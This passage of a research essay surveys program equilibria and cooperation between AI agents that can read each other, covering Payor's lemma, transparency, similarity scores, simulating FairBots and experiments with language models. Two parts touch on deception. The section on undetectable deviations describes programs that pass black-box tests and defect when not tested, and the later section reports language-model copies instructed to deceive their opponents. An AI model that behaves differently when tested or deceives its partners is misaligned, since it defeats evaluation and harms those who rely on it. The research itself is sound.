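Any agent that knows its own probabilities faces a more basic problem. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.9 follows the group strategy and knows that its partner always defects. It gives E a probability of zero, and it knows that it doesn't believe E. It is therefore certain of the statement "if I believe E, then E", because it knows the first part is false. This satisfies its condition for cooperating, so it cooperates and gets nothing.

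The same happens if the agent gives E any probability below 0.9. If the probability is above 0.9, the "if … then" statement is at least as probable as E, so the agent cooperates too. Apart from a possible exception at exactly 0.9, it cooperates whatever it thinks of its partner. Two such agents cooperate with each other, as the lemma implies, but two CooperateBots would do the same.

Payor's lemma doesn't depend on Löb's theorem, but the protection against defectors does. When agents all reason in PA, they act on trust, which Löb's theorem makes equivalent to belief, and agents using a sound system believe only what is true. With probabilities, trust is much easier to achieve than belief.

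Demski's two assumptions don't lead to this result by themselves, because they don't include the agent knowing its own probabilities. But the agents in Kumar's logic know theirs, at least to within any margin, and logical inductors come to know theirs. A designer might try replacing the "if … then" statement with a conditional probability, so that the agent estimates how likely E is given that it believes E. But if the agent knows that it doesn't believe E, this conditional probability is undefined, like the value of cooperating for an EDT agent that is certain to defect.

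### From one strategy to a decision procedure

A designer uses Löb's theorem by making belief in a good outcome bring that outcome about. The general proof-based procedure does this without being told what the good outcome is, by searching for what each act provably implies. Payor's lemma is used the same way, but with *trust* in the outcome in place of belief. Critch's strategy does this for one known game, in which someone has already decided who belongs to the group and what counts as cooperating. A general procedure based on Payor's lemma would have to find a suitable statement x itself.

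It would also have to choose x carefully. The commenter who mentioned assurance contracts warned that acting out a belief is sensible only when the outcome is good. An agent that brought about whatever it expected would help cause bad outcomes as well as good ones.

In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski tries to build the missing procedure by analogy with the Löbian one, but he isn't sure the analogy is right. If the box means provability, the two procedures look closely related, because PA proves □x → x exactly when it proves x. But that equivalence is Löb's theorem, so it doesn't help when the box means high probability, which is the case Demski cares about. He also doubts that his version generalizes Critch's strategy, whose rule refers to the other members of the group. One could give the agent a list of the others and their programs, but Demski is reluctant to, because a general agent should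 be able to identify the other agents from its description of the world.

No such procedure had appeared by May 2026. At that time, *Payor's Lemma*, the LessWrong page that collects work on the subject, still described even the probabilistic lemma as something that might not work out.

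## What partners must see of each other, and whether their designs fit

Most of the programs in the last few sections could read all of each other's code. In practice, a player may know only that its partner runs on the same base model, or how its partner answered some test questions. Players can still cooperate when they see much less than the full source code, provided that a player can't start defecting without changing what its partner sees.

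### Acting on a belief about the partner

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a belief about its partner instead of the partner's code. Both players choose from a fixed list of programs. A rule called a transparency map turns the partner's actual program into a probability for each program on the list, and the player's program receives only those probabilities. Under full transparency, the true program gets a probability of 1. If the partner is completely opaque, the probabilities are the same whichever program it submits.

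DupocBot normally cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its partner will, but it needs a new rule here. It looks for such a proof about each program on the list and cooperates if the total probability of the programs for which it finds one reaches a threshold called its caution.

Suppose its caution is 0.8, and it assigns 85% probability to its partner being another DupocBot and 15% to its being DefectBot. The total is 0.85, so it cooperates. If the partner is in fact DefectBot, it gets nothing. The original DupocBot can't lose this way, because its proof is about the program it is actually playing.

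### Defecting unnoticed

Suppose the partner holds that same 85% and 15% belief whether a player submits DupocBot or DefectBot. A player who expects to face DupocBot should then submit DefectBot, because the partner still cooperates and the player gets 3 points instead of 2.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always do something like this. Whatever program it was going to submit, and whatever belief that program would receive, it could submit another one that takes any act it likes and leaves the partner's belief unchanged. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. The main part of the proof is short:

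1. Take any pair of programs in equilibrium, and hold the partner's program fixed.
2. The player could switch to a program that looks the same to the partner but takes the best act against what the partner is doing.
3. The partner's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so the player would keep the whole gain.
4. In equilibrium no switch brings a gain, so the player's act was already its best response. The same holds for the partner.

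In the prisoner's dilemma, if even one player's deviations are undetectable, that player defects in every pure equilibrium, and its partner then does better by defecting too.

In black-box testing, the partner sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, so the player can submit a program that passes every test and defects on other inputs. Tests can deter this only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

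### How much transparency eight programs need

The theorem may not apply when transparency is partial, so Duclaux and colleagues calculated equilibria for eight programs. These were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot (which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects) and four programs that simulate how the opponent treats other programs. Each program scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 3 and a lone cooperator scored -1.

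With full transparency, both players always cooperated in some equilibria and always defected in others. In one other equilibrium, each player chose among three programs at random, and both cooperated 61% of the time. DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submitted it with a probability of at least 1/9.

The experimenters also simulated populations in which programs met at random and the higher-scoring ones became more common. Every population reached full cooperation. In most of them, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with CooperateBot.

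They then varied transparency, measured as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the belief removes. They used two kinds of transparency map. Behavioural maps made programs look alike if they acted alike against most opponents, and syntactic maps made them look alike if they had similar code.

With behavioural maps and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At a transparency of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold for cooperation was 0.14 with behavioural maps and 0.07 with syntactic ones. Programs with a caution of 1, which cooperate only when certain, needed full transparency to cooperate. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled.

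The jump at 0.48 is less surprising given that these programs switch from defecting to cooperating as soon as a total passes a cutoff. The exact numbers depend on which programs are on the list, and on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes depend on the unsolved question of how long a proof that a search failed must be. Under the opposite assumption there was no single threshold, though high transparency still led to full cooperation. The beliefs cover only the eight programs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a partner's design is new.

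### A single similarity score

A program might need only a single number that measures how different its partner is. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study players who each submit a threshold, and a player's program cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than that threshold. In their simplest example, the observed difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

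If both thresholds are 1, the observed difference never exceeds 1 and both programs cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.8. The distance is now 0.2, so the player's program cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.6, and the partner's only if its noise is at most 0.8. The player defects 40% of the time and its partner 20%. With the usual payoffs, the player gains 0.4 points from its own defections and loses 0.4 from its partner's, so it breaks even. The correlation gap is again one half, because the partner's cooperation falls by half as much as the player's. If each act of cooperation gave the partner 3 points instead of 2, the player would gain 0.4 and lose 0.6.

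It is therefore an equilibrium for both programs to have a threshold of 1, but so is any shared threshold between 0 and 1. With thresholds of 0.3 the programs cooperate 30% of the time, and with thresholds of 0 or below they always defect.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn such a policy. They used a more complicated prisoner's dilemma in which full mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection scored −5. Two networks took turns learning to do as well as possible against each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, play generally ended in mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random networks. Partial cooperation resulted in 26 of these 28 runs, and the average score across all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated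 almost fully after this first stage, but less after they trained against each other.

A similarity score can support an equilibrium only if it gets worse when a player makes its program less cooperative, which is a problem for scores based on unrelated tests. Kundu and colleagues gave language models similarity scores in the prisoner's dilemma and told them which benchmark each score came from, such as a set of moral dilemmas, a personality test or science questions. The choice of benchmark hardly affected how often the models cooperated. Three of the nine models cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

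But a developer could train a model to defect in this one game without changing its answers about science. Partners couldn't detect this deviation, so cooperation based on the science score would no longer be an equilibrium. The models' cooperation shows how they respond to a score, but it doesn't show that the score protects them from defection.

### Simulating the partner

A program that has its partner's code can also run it. Running a large neural network is easy, even though proving what it will output may be impossible. But if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes.

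Oesterheld solved this in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) with a program called the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent acts against it and copies that action. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a version with ε set to 1%.

When two of these programs play each other, each simulation has a 99% chance of starting another one inside it. The chain is certain to end, after 100 programs on average, and fewer than 1% of chains run past 500. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating anything. Each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate with certainty.

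Suppose instead that the opponent cooperates with probability x. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and with the usual payoffs the opponent expects

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x points.

This payoff rises with x as long as ε is below one half, and it reaches 2 when x is 1. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, which makes a pair of grounded FairBots an equilibrium. The program is essentially a form of NicerBot, which cooperates with slightly higher probability than its partner. If the extra probability were a fixed amount, the partner could gain by stopping just short of full cooperation. The grounded FairBot instead adds ε(1 − x), which shrinks to zero only when the partner cooperates fully.

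A larger ε makes the chains shorter but gives more away to defectors:

| ε | Average length of a chain | Score against DefectBot | DefectBot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 programs | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 10 programs | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 25% | 4 programs | 0.75 | 1.50 |

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times as a weakness of the method. The grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does.

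Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program instead copies the opponent's simulated move. He shows that other strategies for repeated two-player games can become programs for one-shot games in the same way.

With three players, each program that doesn't stop has to simulate two others. When ε is 1%, each simulation leads to 1.98 new ones on average, so the number nearly doubles at each level and may grow forever. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) designed programs that work with more players and can sustain a full range of cooperative outcomes if they can all read the same random numbers. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can't sustain every outcome that programs can sustain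 by comparing their texts.

### Which designs cooperate with each other

Each of these programs cooperates with its own copies, but two players may have chosen different designs. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by open-source AI. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, and each values street cleaning in its own town at 3. Giving a dollar to climate work instead of street cleaning leaves a fund 1 unit worse off and the other fund 2 units better off, just as cooperating does in the usual payoffs. Each fund's AI might contain code specific to its own cause, and then a program that compares texts would never find a match.

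Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* checks four less brittle designs against one another: FairBot, PrudentBot, the grounded FairBot and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". With one adjustment to PrudentBot, every pair cooperates and forms an equilibrium. CliqueBot, which compares program texts, does not reach mutual cooperation with any of them.

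The grounded FairBot fits so well with the proof-based designs because it behaves much like a copy of its partner. If the partner cooperates, it does too, whether it copies the partner or cooperates outright. CIMCIC can read this off the code, which is all it needs to cooperate, so this pair doesn't need Löb's theorem. FairBot does need it:

1. Suppose it is provable that the grounded FairBot cooperates. Then FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.
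2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot.
3. So if it is provable that the grounded FairBot cooperates, it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, this is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, but the grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is 99%, this version cooperates with a grounded FairBot whose ε is 1%. If ε is 5%, it defects, and the grounded FairBot cooperates only 5% of the time. Two designers could therefore each make a reasonable choice and still fail to get cooperation because θ or ε is a few percentage points too high.

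The note ignores limits on proof length, under which even two PrudentBots might not cooperate. Researchers also have no accepted definition of a robust program. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld said that robustness is an intuitive idea and that some questions have no clear answer, such as how severely to punish a partner that cooperates 95% of the time.

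### Choosing among good outcomes

It is fairly obvious which outcome the programs should aim for in the prisoner's dilemma, but less so in Chicken. Suppose again that if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 points and the second gets 1. If both swerve, they get 2 each, and if both go straight, they crash and get nothing.

Two players, Ann and Bob, submit programs that can read each other and see the same random draw. Each program carries out its part of a plan if it proves that the other will carry out the rest. If both programs have the same plan, then by Löb's theorem they both follow it. The plan could be a fair draw to decide who goes straight, which gives each player 2 points on average. It could also be a draw that lets Bob go straight three times in four, which gives him 2.5 on average and Ann 1.5. The theorem applies to both plans, so it gives the players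 no basis for choosing between them.

If Ann's program accepts only the fair draw and Bob's accepts only the weighted one, neither can prove that the other will follow its plan, because the other won't. The outcome then depends on what each program does when it finds no proof, and if both go straight, they crash.

Ann's fallback could be to go straight slightly more than a third of the time, which again leaves Bob with less than the 2 points he would get from the fair draw. Bob's program can likewise go straight 60% of the time, which leaves Ann with at most 1.4 points, less than the 1.5 she would get from his plan. If both programs use their fallbacks, Ann and Bob each do worse than under either plan. The threat of this outcome helps only if the players foresee it when they write their programs.

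A program could accept several plans, but if both programs accept more than one, they need a further rule for choosing among them.

Similarity scores settle this kind of disagreement in some games. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that if the score meets a few conditions, such as exact copies counting as most similar, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Roughly, this is because a player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out deals in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 70% of the time.

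The theorem covers symmetric games in which each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other does. It doesn't cover Chicken, because going straight raises a driver's payoff by 1 point if the other swerves but lowers it by 1 point if the other goes straight.

### Language models that write and read programs

Language models can read a partner's code without formally proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In one condition, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so that a name like "Tit for Tat" couldn't reveal the answer.

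| Model | Original code, direct answer | Original code, reasoning first | Renamed code, direct answer | Renamed code, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 41.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4% | 75.1% | 43.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| o4-mini (always reasons) | – | 87.6% | – | 84.2% |

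These models are now well behind the best, but 88% accuracy would still be enough to support cooperation in the twin game. If a partner cooperates with programs it judges cooperative, and its judgments are right 88% of the time, the correlation gap is 0.76, well above one half.

The comparison favours the models, though, because nobody wrote these 239 programs to mislead a reader. The models also had to predict how a program would act toward a simple cooperator, while a program like FairBot has to predict how its opponent will act toward FairBot itself.

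Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, a copy saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which then played ten rounds of a game. The programs could read each other's code while playing. Some copies had instructions to maximize their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

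The deceptive models didn't score much better than their opponents, and all three types generally did best against the cooperative ones. In simulated populations playing the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated game where players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximizers always took over.

The programs relied much less on reading their opponent's code after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. This limits what the experiment can show about one-shot games, because over ten rounds a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading any code.

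### Strategies in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) removes code and repetition. Each strategy is a short document in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' documents and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies.

Each pair plays two rounds, with each player taking each role once. Extra units are worth less the more a player has, so over the two rounds each player scores 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, that player scores 3.43 and the other scores 7.55. Each pair is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, though sharing lowers a player's own score unusually little for how much it raises the other's.

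Glass entered nine strategies. Mirror scored highest, at 59.06. It shares with a recipient exactly when that recipient would share with it. Generous, which always shares, scored 48.08, and Selfish, which always takes, came last with 40.43.

When Mirror meets its own copy, sharing and taking are both consistent with the document. Löb's theorem would settle the question for two FairBots, but here the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, simply chose sharing. Two other models also judged all 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 on 79 and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The disagreements were all about how a strategy should treat someone based on how that person treats others.

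Two of the best strategies differed on this. Coalition, which came second, takes from defectors and from anyone who shares with defectors, including Generous. Chivalry, which came third, treats each recipient as that recipient would treat Generous, so it takes from Coalition, and Coalition takes from it.

Glass modelled populations in which high-scoring strategies spread. Under strong selection, 79.6% of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with Coalition, Mirror and another conditional cooperator in equal shares, while Generous almost disappeared. In the other 20.4%, Chivalry and Generous survived and Coalition nearly disappeared.

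These figures come from nine documents and a judge with no stake in the game, so other strategies could easily change them. But they show that two conditionally cooperative designs can still work badly together. Total welfare in the two final populations differed by only 0.3%, yet Coalition and Chivalry each scored 4.11 instead of 6.87 when they met.
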